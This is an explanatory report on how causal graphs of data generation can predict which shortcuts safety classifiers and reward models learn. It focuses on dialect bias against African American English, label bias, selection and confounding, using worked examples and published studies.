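# Using causal models of data generation to predict which shortcuts safety classifiers will learn

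## What are safety classifiers, shortcuts and causal graphs?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for harm or quality. Online platforms use them to find abusive posts, and chatbot developers use them to block dangerous requests and to train chatbots to give better answers. Safety classifiers learn from labelled examples and often pick up shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue, such as a dialect, a topic or a stock phrase, that correlates with a label but doesn't itself make a text harmful or good.

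A well-known case involves Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores for phrases with the same meaning. Perspective scored "What's up, bro!" as 7% toxic and "Wussup, n*gga!" as 90% toxic, although speakers of African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, understand the second as a friendly greeting. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the problem also affects other models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that models which score chatbot answers match human preferences less often on AAE texts, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models still rate AAE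 tweets less favourably.

The crowdworkers whose labels trained Perspective saw each text without metadata, so they weren't told who was speaking. Someone who knew this, and knew how AAE speakers use the word in the greeting, might have predicted the error before training. Could they have done so using a diagram of how the training data arose?

### Safety filters and reward models

A safety classifier marks posts, prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. To train one, a developer collects texts, obtains a label for each, and adjusts the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the recorded labels. The usual penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The penalty is about 0.05 when p = 0.95 and about 3 when p = 0.05. It depends on the recorded label rather than on whether the text is actually harmful, so if the annotators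 made a systematic mistake, a model that copies the mistake gets a lower penalty than one that avoids it.

A language model trained to do this job is called a guard model. It typically sits beside a chatbot and inspects its inputs, its outputs or both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such model, lists what the system may do with a request after inspection: allow it, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models and found F1 scores on prompts between roughly 40% and 91%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that the model flags. *TRACE* also reports the two error rates that matter most in practice, the false positive rate (the share of safe content that a model flags) and the false negative rate (the share of unsafe content that it lets through).

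Current guard models are trained on data from several sources. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, used for Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team split its safety policy into fine categories, collected seed prompts for each, and had language models write more. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the unlabelled material, using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. To keep the model from learning shortcuts such as treating the word "make" as a sign of danger, the team paired the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" with the safe prompt "How to make a cake", though this precaution covers only the cues somebody thought of.

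A reward model scores a chatbot's responses for quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for these models, describes the score as a single number, learned from preference data, that tracks some aspects of a text's quality. The score has two main uses. Reinforcement learning uses it to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

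Annotators rarely give such numbers directly. They see a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and pick the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers one item with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives

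P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives y₁ a score of 2 and y₂ a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose y₁ in 73% of cases. If the annotator chose y₁, the training penalty is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose y₂, the penalty is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training raises y₂'s score relative to y₁'s, eventually above it. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because the penalty depends only on the difference. Anything that regularly differs between chosen and rejected responses can therefore lower the penalty, whether or not it is related to quality.

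### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), now the standard account of the problem, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses cows on a beach. Another is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In this report, a shortcut is a cue that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when the data change.

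All parts of that definition have to hold, and people often conflate them. A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but doesn't show that a model uses it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. To find out whether a particular model does this, one has to vary the length of a response while keeping its content the same, and see whether the score changes.

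A feature's correlation with the label and a classifier's reliance on that feature can even move in opposite directions. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained classifiers on different thirds of one collection of tweets. They measured how strongly swear words correlated with the toxic label in each third, and what share of harmless tweets with swear words each classifier flagged (the false positive rate). In a random third, the correlation was 0.67 and the false positive rate was 67%. In a third chosen by discarding tweets that simple classifiers could easily predict, the correlation was lower, at 0.60, but the false positive rate was still about 68%. In a third made up of tweets that were easy for a model to learn, the correlation was higher, at 0.77, but the false positive rate was only 60%. False positives are an imperfect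 measure of how much a model relies on swear words, but these results show that correlations alone are not enough to predict a model's behaviour.

The harm done when a cue fails depends on where the classifier runs. A filter that treats talk of weapons as dangerous may cause little trouble on a recipe site, but on a service for journalists or security staff it will block legitimate work. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns of this failure in guard models that rely on keywords. A reward model's errors also spread to the language model trained on its scores, so if the scores favor long answers, the language model learns to write long answers.

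### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram that uses arrows to show which variables influence which others when the data is generated. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B even when every other variable is held fixed. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out any direct influence of A on B. The arrows cannot form a loop, so no variable can cause itself.

An invented platform has two forums, one for politics and one for recipes. Its owner wants a filter for personal attacks, so she collects posts and pays annotators to label them, showing them only the text. Six variables are enough to describe this example: the forum, the post's dialect, whether the post is actually an attack, its wording, the annotators' label, and whether the post enters the dataset. "Wording" appears on both lines of the diagram but is a single variable.

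```
forum → dialect → wording → label
forum → attack  → wording → entry into the dataset
```

The graph has separate variables for whether a post is an attack and whether annotators labeled it toxic. This distinction matters for the greeting that Perspective scored at 90%. Annotators may react to a word and mark a friendly post as toxic, an error called label bias. A model trained on such labels can predict them accurately and still misjudge which posts are harmful.

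In this graph, dialect influences the label only through the wording, so the wording is a **mediator**. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share the same value of it. An analyst who conditions on the wording compares only posts with identical text, and will find no link between dialect and label. That is a poor reason to call the labels fair, because the comparison removes the only route by which dialect affects them.

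**Common cause.** Suppose the politics and recipe forums each have 1,000 posts. In the politics forum, 80% of posts are in AAE and 30% are attacks. In the recipe forum, 20% are in AAE and 10% are attacks. Within each forum, AAE posts and other posts have the same rate of attacks. When the forums are pooled, however, 26% of AAE posts are attacks (260 of 1,000), compared with 14% of other posts (140 of 1,000). Dialect and attack are associated because the forum affects both, although neither influences the other. Confounding is an association that arises from a common cause, and here it disappears within each forum.

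**Collider.** The wording is a collider, a variable that two arrows point into, in this case one from dialect and one from attack. Unlike a common cause, a collider creates an association between the two only when we condition on it. Suppose the owner gathers only posts that contain a word from a list of slurs and insults. Say such a word appears in 80% of attacks in either dialect, in 25% of harmless AAE posts, because speakers use some of these words among friends, and in 5% of other harmless posts. In the politics forum, the search then returns 332 AAE posts, of which 192 (58%) are attacks, and 55 other posts, of which 48 (87%) are attacks. Dialect and attack are associated in the gathered posts, although they were unrelated in the forum.

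This association is due to selection, meaning that entry into the dataset depends on both variables, here through the wording. Selection can arise in real datasets, such as one of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues examined, which began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) treats confounding and selection as the two mechanisms that can tie a label to an irrelevant attribute without a causal link between them. Both mechanisms can change from one setting to the next while the rest of the graph stays the same.

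**d-separation** is the rule for reading associations off a graph of any size. Take two variables and a set of variables that one conditions on. A path between the two is open if every collider on it is in the set or has a descendant in the set, and no other variable on the path is in the set. Otherwise the path is blocked. If all paths are blocked, the set d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given that set in every distribution the graph can represent. (Concluding the reverse, that open paths mean dependence, takes an extra assumption called faithfulness.)

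In the example, two paths connect dialect and attack. The path through the forum is open until we condition on the forum. The path through the wording is blocked because the wording is a collider, so conditioning on the forum alone separates dialect from attack. In the dataset from the word search, however, every post has passed a test that depends on the wording. Entry into the dataset is therefore a descendant of the collider, and selecting on it opens the path through the wording. The owner could have worked out before collecting any posts that sorting them by forum would not close this path.

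**Intervention.** Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which deletes the arrows into it. Suppose editors rewrite all 2,000 posts in AAE without changing their meaning. Of these posts, 400 (20%) are attacks, and that share would be the same if the editors had used another dialect. In the usual notation, P(attack | do(dialect = AAE)) is 20%, whereas the observed P(attack | dialect = AAE) was 26%. The labels may well change, however, because the arrows from dialect to wording and from wording to label remain.

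A **counterfactual** is the text one writer would have produced in the other dialect, with the same intention and the same reader. An intervention, by contrast, concerns a whole population of posts. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text that would have appeared had attribute Z been set to z, with all else fixed. They call a model counterfactually invariant if it gives X(z) and X(z′) the same score. The difference between interventions and counterfactuals matters in practice because a change of dialect could raise the scores of half the posts and lower the other half by as much, which would leave the average unchanged even though every writer's score had changed. Nobody observes both versions of a natural post, so pairs such as the two greetings are reconstructions, and a critic can always ask whether using "bro" keeps everything else fixed.

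The causal graph depends on how the data was produced. On the hypothetical platform, the text came first and was then labeled. For its synthetic prompts, the Qwen team started with a category of harm and had a model write text to fit it, so an arrow runs from category to wording.

### Measuring success when the data change

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on test examples drawn from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share on examples from a systematically different source. Geirhos and colleagues stress that in-distribution tests cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because a model using either one can pass.

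Suppose a filter on the invented platform flags every post that contains a listed word. It correctly classifies 80% of attacks, 75% of harmless AAE posts and 95% of other harmless posts. Its overall accuracy is 90% in the recipe forum but 79% in the politics forum. The rule and its accuracy on each kind of post are the same in both forums, but the politics forum has a larger share of attacks and AAE posts.

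Such a change in mixture does not affect worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of label and attribute and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The word filter does worst on harmless AAE posts, with 75% accuracy in both forums. Worst-group accuracy can be far below the average. In a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water, their standard image model distinguished waterbirds from landbirds with 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. When a language model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, in a dataset where words like "never" are correlated with contradiction, it reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

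*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changing data, includes comments on online articles, each marked for which of eight identities it mentions, such as Muslim, Black and LGBTQ. Combining each identity with the toxic and non-toxic labels gives 16 overlapping groups. AAE is not among the eight identities, so a filter could do well in all 16 groups and still flag the greeting. Adding a column for dialect wouldn't help if the annotators had marked the greeting as toxic, because the test would then count the flag as correct. Measuring worst-group accuracy usefully requires trustworthy labels and a list of attributes chosen in advance, and a causal graph of the data is one possible source for that list.

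## How do harm labels become tied to annotators, topics and dialects?

Researchers built most public datasets of abusive posts by searching a platform for posts, keeping some of them, and having people label the text. Seven variables are enough to describe this process: the topic of the conversation, the author's dialect, whether the post is truly harmful, its text, whether it enters the dataset, the annotator who reads it, and the label the annotator records.

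```
topic → dialect   → text → recorded label ← annotator
topic → true harm → text → entry into the dataset
topic → text
```

This graph extends the one for the invented platform and has eight arrows. Topic replaces forum and can also affect the text directly. The annotator is now a variable.

"True harm" means that a post attacks or demeans someone, in the judgment of a reader who knows the dialect and the situation.

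Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The graph has no arrow from dialect to true harm, which amounts to assuming that AAE speakers attack people no more often than others who discuss the same topic. Sap and colleagues made a similar assumption in their 2019 study, and noted that checking it would take a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. The graph also has no arrow from dialect to annotator, and this omission would be wrong for a platform that sends posts to reviewers by region.

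### Dialect and the recorded label

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. A classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. Tweets counted as inoffensive if the annotators had not marked them as offensive, so these error rates don't include any mistakes by the annotators.

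The pattern also appears in other collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods ("black-aligned") and from users whose language resembled that of white ones. The table shows the share of tweets that received one selected label from each dataset.

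| How researchers found the tweets | Who labelled them | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 terms they considered hateful | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| The same search, partly relabelled | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech | US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
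| Ten keywords and phrases | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Random tweets, plus negative ones with Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The "racism" label in the first dataset was the only negative label in the five datasets that went significantly more often to white-aligned tweets. The classifier gave it to fewer than 1% of tweets in either group.

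None of these figures isolates the cause, because a correlation between dialect and label combines the associations along every open path between them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of such bias in toxicity models: who uses the platform, labellers' biases, and how researchers choose items to label. These correspond roughly to confounding, label bias and selection.

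In the graph, label bias follows the path dialect → text → recorded label. Confounding by topic follows the path dialect ← topic → true harm → text → recorded label, and could tie dialect to toxic labels even if annotators made no mistakes. Selection opens the path dialect → text ← true harm, which can link dialect to true harm in the selected data.

To narrow this down, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contain the same word. Among tweets with "n*gga", the classifier trained on the Hatebase collection predicted hate speech less often for black-aligned tweets than for white-aligned ones (58% against 65%), and offensive language more often (42% against 35%). It therefore flagged nearly every tweet with the word in both groups. Among tweets with "b*tch", the classifier trained on the last dataset in the table predicted hate speech for 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of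 white-aligned ones. Comparing tweets that share a word controls only for differences in how often the groups use that word. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out real differences in abuse between the two groups.

They also worried that their dialect estimates might depend on the same words that mark abuse. Sap and colleagues partially checked this by running their classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey. Tweets by African American authors were still 1.5 times as likely as those by white authors to be labelled offensive.

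### Changing what annotators know

To isolate label bias, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of annotators label the same 1,351 tweets, with five people in each group labelling each tweet. The control group saw only the text. Another group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could be offensive to anyone, annotators answered yes 42.5% of the time in the control group, 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the race.

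A formula makes the difference from the dataset correlations clear. Write the recorded label as

L = f(T, A),

where T is the text and A is the annotator, including what the annotator knows about the author. A dataset correlation compares the average L of AAE posts with the average L of other posts. The two groups of posts contain different texts, which differ in topic, in true harm and in how they got into the dataset, so any of these could explain the gap. The experiment compares f(T, A) with f(T, A′) for the same tweets. Topic, true harm and entry into the dataset are identical in every condition, so they cannot explain the drop from 42.5% to 33.1%.

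This intervention changes what annotators know and how the text affects the label. It doesn't change the arrow from dialect to text, because the tweets are the same. It also adds an arrow that ordinary annotation lacks, directly from dialect to the label, because annotators now see the dialect as well as the words.

The experiment doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct. Annotators in the two informed groups read instructions saying that certain words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. When annotators were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, seeing the dialect made no significant difference, although seeing the race did. The safest conclusion is that a substantial share of "offensive" labels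 on AAE tweets depends on what annotators know about the speaker.

### Who the annotators are

Evidence for the arrow from annotator to label comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Everyone read the same text, so differences between their ratings must come from the annotators.

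Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was large (−0.51), and its square corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in ratings. For AAE posts, the same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of how racist the posts were, which is less than 1% of the variation. No belief was significantly associated with how offensive annotators found the AAE posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in those ratings.

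The results were somewhat stronger in a larger set of 571 posts, each rated by six of 173 annotators. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The gap in racism ratings was wider for posts that contained "n*gga". Because political views, traditionalism and racist beliefs tend to go together, the results cannot show which of them matters most.

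The weak results for AAE are compatible with the priming experiment because the two designs detect different things. Comparing annotators reveals only what they disagree about. If nearly all of them misread a friendly AAE post as offensive, their beliefs won't predict who marks it that way, even though nearly all the labels are wrong.

Replacing one group of annotators with a more socially aware one may therefore not help much. A classifier trained on labels from the activists in the table predicted sexism about twice as often for black-aligned tweets. Recruiting Black annotators without asking whether they know the dialect is also not enough, because not all African Americans use AAE.

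For some posts, no annotator could give the right label from the text alone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but innocent if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The word "n*gga" raises the same problem. Critics of the Hatebase collection objected that it should never count as offensive, because AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues, whose lead author also built that collection, replied that this leaves open what to do when a white user directs the word at a Black user. An annotator who sees only the text has to guess, and will guess based on what they think is the usual case.

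### Topics and identity terms

A harmless word can predict a toxic label even when annotators make no mistakes. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 labelled comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall. "Homosexual" appeared in 0.8% of toxic comments and 0.2% overall, while "atheist" was about equally common in both. Early models trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

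About 10% of the comments were toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of all comments containing the word "gay" were toxic (3% × 10% ÷ 0.5% = 60%). The labels on those comments may well be correct. Attackers use the word as an insult, which is an effect of true harm on text, and discussions of sexuality may attract more attacks, which is confounding by topic. The same word would be a weak predictor of toxicity on a site where gay people talk about their own lives.

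The way researchers look for posts can make such associations much stronger. A random sample contains too little abuse to be useful. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so 10,000 random tweets would contain 10 to 300 abusive ones. Researchers therefore search for words or topics that tend to go with abuse.

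The first dataset in the table came from such a search, and many of its sexist tweets are about women who commentate on football. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in that dataset. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on it and then collected 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

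They also removed 25 topic words, about 0.2% of the dataset's vocabulary, and retrained the classifier. Its F1 score on that dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they removed the 17 search terms instead, the score fell to 76.3, so the classifier had learned to use the search terms as cues. With all words included, it scored between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. Those datasets also differ in platform and definition of abuse, so sampling accounts for only part of that drop.

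Authors, like topics, can be a common cause. In this dataset, two users wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one user wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well by recognising these users' style and favourite subjects. The graph has no author variable, but it would be reasonable to add one, with arrows to dialect, true harm and text, for any dataset with so few abusive users.

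The words "football" and "gay" can both be suspicious, but they lead to different predictions. The link between "football" and abuse came largely from the search used to collect the tweets, so it should almost vanish in a random sample of tweets. People on Wikipedia probably do use "gay" to attack each other, so a random sample of comments from the same pages should still show a link to abuse. Drawing such a sample is a fairly easy way to tell selection from confounding.

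### Selection by keyword

Keyword searches affect which dialects appear in a dataset, as well as which topics. Davidson and colleagues explain that AAE is over-represented in the Hatebase collection because some terms on the list are common among AAE speakers and appear on Twitter more often than the other terms.

The search terms probably linked AAE to the "offensive" label, which over-representation alone would not do. In a simple classifier that Sap and colleagues examined, "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" counted as evidence that a tweet was harmless. These words are on the Hatebase list but usually have innocent meanings. The search thus brought in many AAE tweets through words that annotators often mark as offensive, and some other tweets through words like "bird" and "yankees". This would connect AAE with the label even if annotators treated each word the same way in every dialect.

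On the invented platform, selection had the opposite effect and made AAE posts look safer than other posts. A causal graph shows that such a link can arise, but finding its direction requires knowing which words were on the list and who uses them.

Selection can also remove a dialect from the data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from the text used to train language models, and that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% of documents in some major datasets. A biased safety filter can therefore affect the training data of later models, including models that are then used to label posts.

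### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label training data, so the annotator in the graph may not be a person. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether using models as annotators stops labels from depending on dialect. The experiment used 20 short messages, each written in both standard American English and AAE with the same content. Nineteen language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each version was toxic and whether it expressed anger.

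Of the 19 models, 18 called the AAE version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 found anger in the AAE version more often, by 15 points on average, although only nine of these gaps were individually statistically significant. The AAE versions differed in features such as "ain't", double negatives and dropped forms of "to be". Törnberg does not list reclaimed slurs among these features, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

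The priming experiment changed what annotators knew about the same text. Törnberg instead intervened on dialect, changing the text while keeping the annotators the same. This intervention tests the whole path from dialect through text to label, which an ordinary comparison of AAE tweets with other tweets cannot do. For example, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average score of 0.28 and 10,000 standard English tweets an average of 0.15, but the tweets differed in content and nobody checked which ones were actually toxic.

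Törnberg's experiment used only 20 pairs, and because every model judged the same pairs, the 19 results are not independent. The AAE versions came from applying a list of dialect features to a text, and a native speaker might have written them differently.

A bias that nearly all models share is hard to remove by combining them. Voting among models, which the Qwen team used for its labels, works well against mistakes that models make independently, but if most of the models rate AAE as more toxic, the majority vote will too. Törnberg adds that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human labels, is unlikely to reveal the problem. The human labels may well contain the same bias. Models that supply preference labels for reward models could also pass on the bias. Labels taken from chatbots' refusals might be biased in the other direction, since the two chatbots that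 Haq and Saldías tested refused less often when the instruction was in AAE.

One alternative is to ask people who know the dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did this for emotion labels on a sample of 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Three African American annotators fluent in AAE provided the reference labels for tweets with many AAE features, and all 12 annotators provided them for the rest. Measured against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly labeled 25% of tweets with few AAE features as angry, and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini made fewer such errors, but its error rate was still 2.8 times as high on tweets with many AAE features as on those with few.

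On joy, anger and disgust, the models agreed more with annotators who didn't speak AAE than with those who did. Profanity and related features of AAE were also more strongly associated with the labels from the models and the non-speakers than with those from the AAE speakers. The graph predicts this pattern if non-speakers' labels shaped the models, but the pattern doesn't prove that they did.

The fluent annotators generally reported more emotion than the others, including anger, so the gap probably didn't arise because they were slow to see anger. But only three annotators were fluent, and about a quarter of the tweets with many AAE features had a label from just one person. Anger also differs from harm, and nobody has shown that toxicity labels would shift by a similar amount.

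Newer systems still have the underlying problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. They checked whether each system could tell harmful posts from similar-looking harmless ones, such as an insult and a friendly remark containing the same slur. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The researchers argue that systems which judge posts by vocabulary will flag harmless speech and miss harm in polite or unfamiliar wording. Their results mainly concern languages rather than dialects, so they support the general argument more than any particular claim about AAE.

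### What remains after balancing by dialect

Balancing the data by dialect does not remove label bias. A developer who finds that dialect predicts the label may try to balance the data by including equal numbers of posts in each dialect, or by making the share of toxic labels the same in each, but biased labels remain in the data either way.

Suppose the owner of the invented platform collects 1,000 AAE posts and 1,000 other posts, with 200 attacks in each group. Her annotators recognise every attack, but they also mark 160 of the 800 harmless AAE posts as toxic. As a result, 36% of the AAE posts and 20% of the others are labelled toxic. The groups are already the same size, so she randomly discards AAE posts labelled toxic until they make up 20% of the remaining AAE posts, which leaves 160 of the original 360.

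Dialect no longer predicts the label. However, about 71 of the 160 remaining posts are harmless (44%, as before), so a filter trained on them can still learn that certain friendly expressions are toxic. The owner has also lost 111 of the 200 real attacks in AAE, so the filter has fewer examples of attacks in that dialect to learn from.

Balancing leaves all eight arrows of the graph in place, because discarding posts doesn't change how people wrote or labelled the rest. It changes only how posts are selected for the dataset, which now depends on dialect and label as well as on the text. The path from dialect through text to the label is as biased as before. The arrows from topic are also unchanged, so a filter trained on equal numbers of AAE and other posts could still flag every mention of football.

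Balancing works better when the labels are right and the data lack harmless examples. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing identity terms such as "gay" to the training data. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. On artificial sentences about different identities, the probability that the model ranked a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. On ordinary comments, it barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't help.

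The same method would fail for AAE if annotators who misread the dialect labelled the added posts. The developer would then need to get better labels, for example by asking fluent speakers to label the posts or by translating the posts into standard English and labelling the translations.

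## What does a causal graph predict about a classifier?

A causal graph of a dataset shows how its posts and labels came about, but it doesn't include the classifier that somebody later trains on them. Counterfactual invariance connects the two. In the notation of Veitch and colleagues, a classifier f is invariant to an attribute Z, such as dialect, if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

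where X(z) is the text with Z set to z.

A developer can't observe both versions of a real post, but can check how a classifier's scores relate to dialect across a dataset. The causal graph determines what that relation would be if the classifier were invariant to dialect.

### Three parts of a text

Veitch and colleagues sort the content of a text by its causal relation to the attribute Z and the label Y. This avoids the hopeless task of listing everything in a post that might matter, such as topic, tone and writing quality. The attribute-free part is whatever Z doesn't influence. If Z is dialect, this might include what the writer accuses somebody of. The label-free part has no causal link to Y, like a dialect spelling that annotators overlook. The shared part has a causal link to both Z and Y, like a word that comes from the dialect and that annotators react to. A classifier is invariant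 exactly when it uses only the attribute-free part.

How these parts connect depends on whether the text or the label came first. The dashed lines stand for confounding or selection.

```
Text first (causal direction)
  attribute-free part → label
  attribute → shared part → label
  attribute → label-free part
  attribute - - - label

Label first (anti-causal direction)
  label → attribute-free part
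  label → shared part ← attribute
  attribute → label-free part
  attribute - - - label
```

Votes on whether a product review is helpful are text-first because shoppers read the review before they vote. A film's star rating is label-first because the reviewer writes the text to explain it. In safety data, annotated posts are text-first and the Qwen team's synthetic prompts are label-first.

The causal direction between text and label is sometimes debatable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a writer may have had the label in mind from the start. In moderation data, true harm comes before the text and the recorded label comes after it, so a developer has to decide which one Y stands for before using the theory.

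### What invariance looks like in the data

Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier must satisfy an independence condition, which they call its signature. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Order | Further conditions | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | None | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Text first | No selection; confounding allowed | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Text first | No confounding; selection allowed; purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

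If Z is dialect, f(X) ⊥ Z means that the scores have the same distribution in every dialect, and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y means that this holds among posts with the same label. Fairness researchers call these conditions demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively. An association is purely spurious if, once we know the attribute and the attribute-free part of the text, the rest of the text gives no more information about the label.

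The signatures follow from d-separation. In label-first data, every open path between the attribute-free part and the attribute runs through the label, so conditioning on the label closes them all. In text-first data without selection, the label is a collider on every path between the two, so the paths are already closed and conditioning on the label would open them.

Selection changes this because entry into the dataset depends on both the label and the attribute, which opens a path between them. Conditioning on the label closes that path but can open two others, one through the shared part and one through a confounder, so the last row of the table rules out both.

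Veitch and colleagues push a classifier towards invariance by adding one of two penalties to its training objective. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of scores differs between values of Z. The conditional penalty measures this difference separately for each label and adds up the results. Both require a record of Z or of a proxy for it, but no rewritten texts.

The theory also assumes that the attribute-free part is independent of the attribute, but topic can make the two dependent. On the invented platform, the politics forum has more AAE posts and more attacks, so even a perfect filter flags 26% of AAE posts and 14% of the others. The marginal penalty would treat this gap as a fault. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too conservative when a common cause of this kind exists.

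*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general rule that solves this problem. If a set of variables removes the confounding, an invariant classifier's scores must be independent of the attribute among cases with the same values of those variables. On the platform, the forum alone removes the confounding. The perfect filter flags 30% of posts in each dialect within the politics forum, and 10% of posts in each dialect within the recipe forum.

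### A worked example of label bias

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts in dialect A and 1,000 in dialect B, and 10% of each are harmful. Annotators flag all the harmful posts, but also flag 20% of the harmless A posts and 5% of the harmless B posts.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, labelled toxic | 180 | 45 |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 720 | 855 |
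| Share labelled toxic | 28% | 14.5% |

In both dialects, a filter that predicts the recorded labels perfectly flags every post labelled toxic and none labelled harmless. It therefore satisfies f ⊥ Z given Y, but it also repeats all of the annotators' mistakes.

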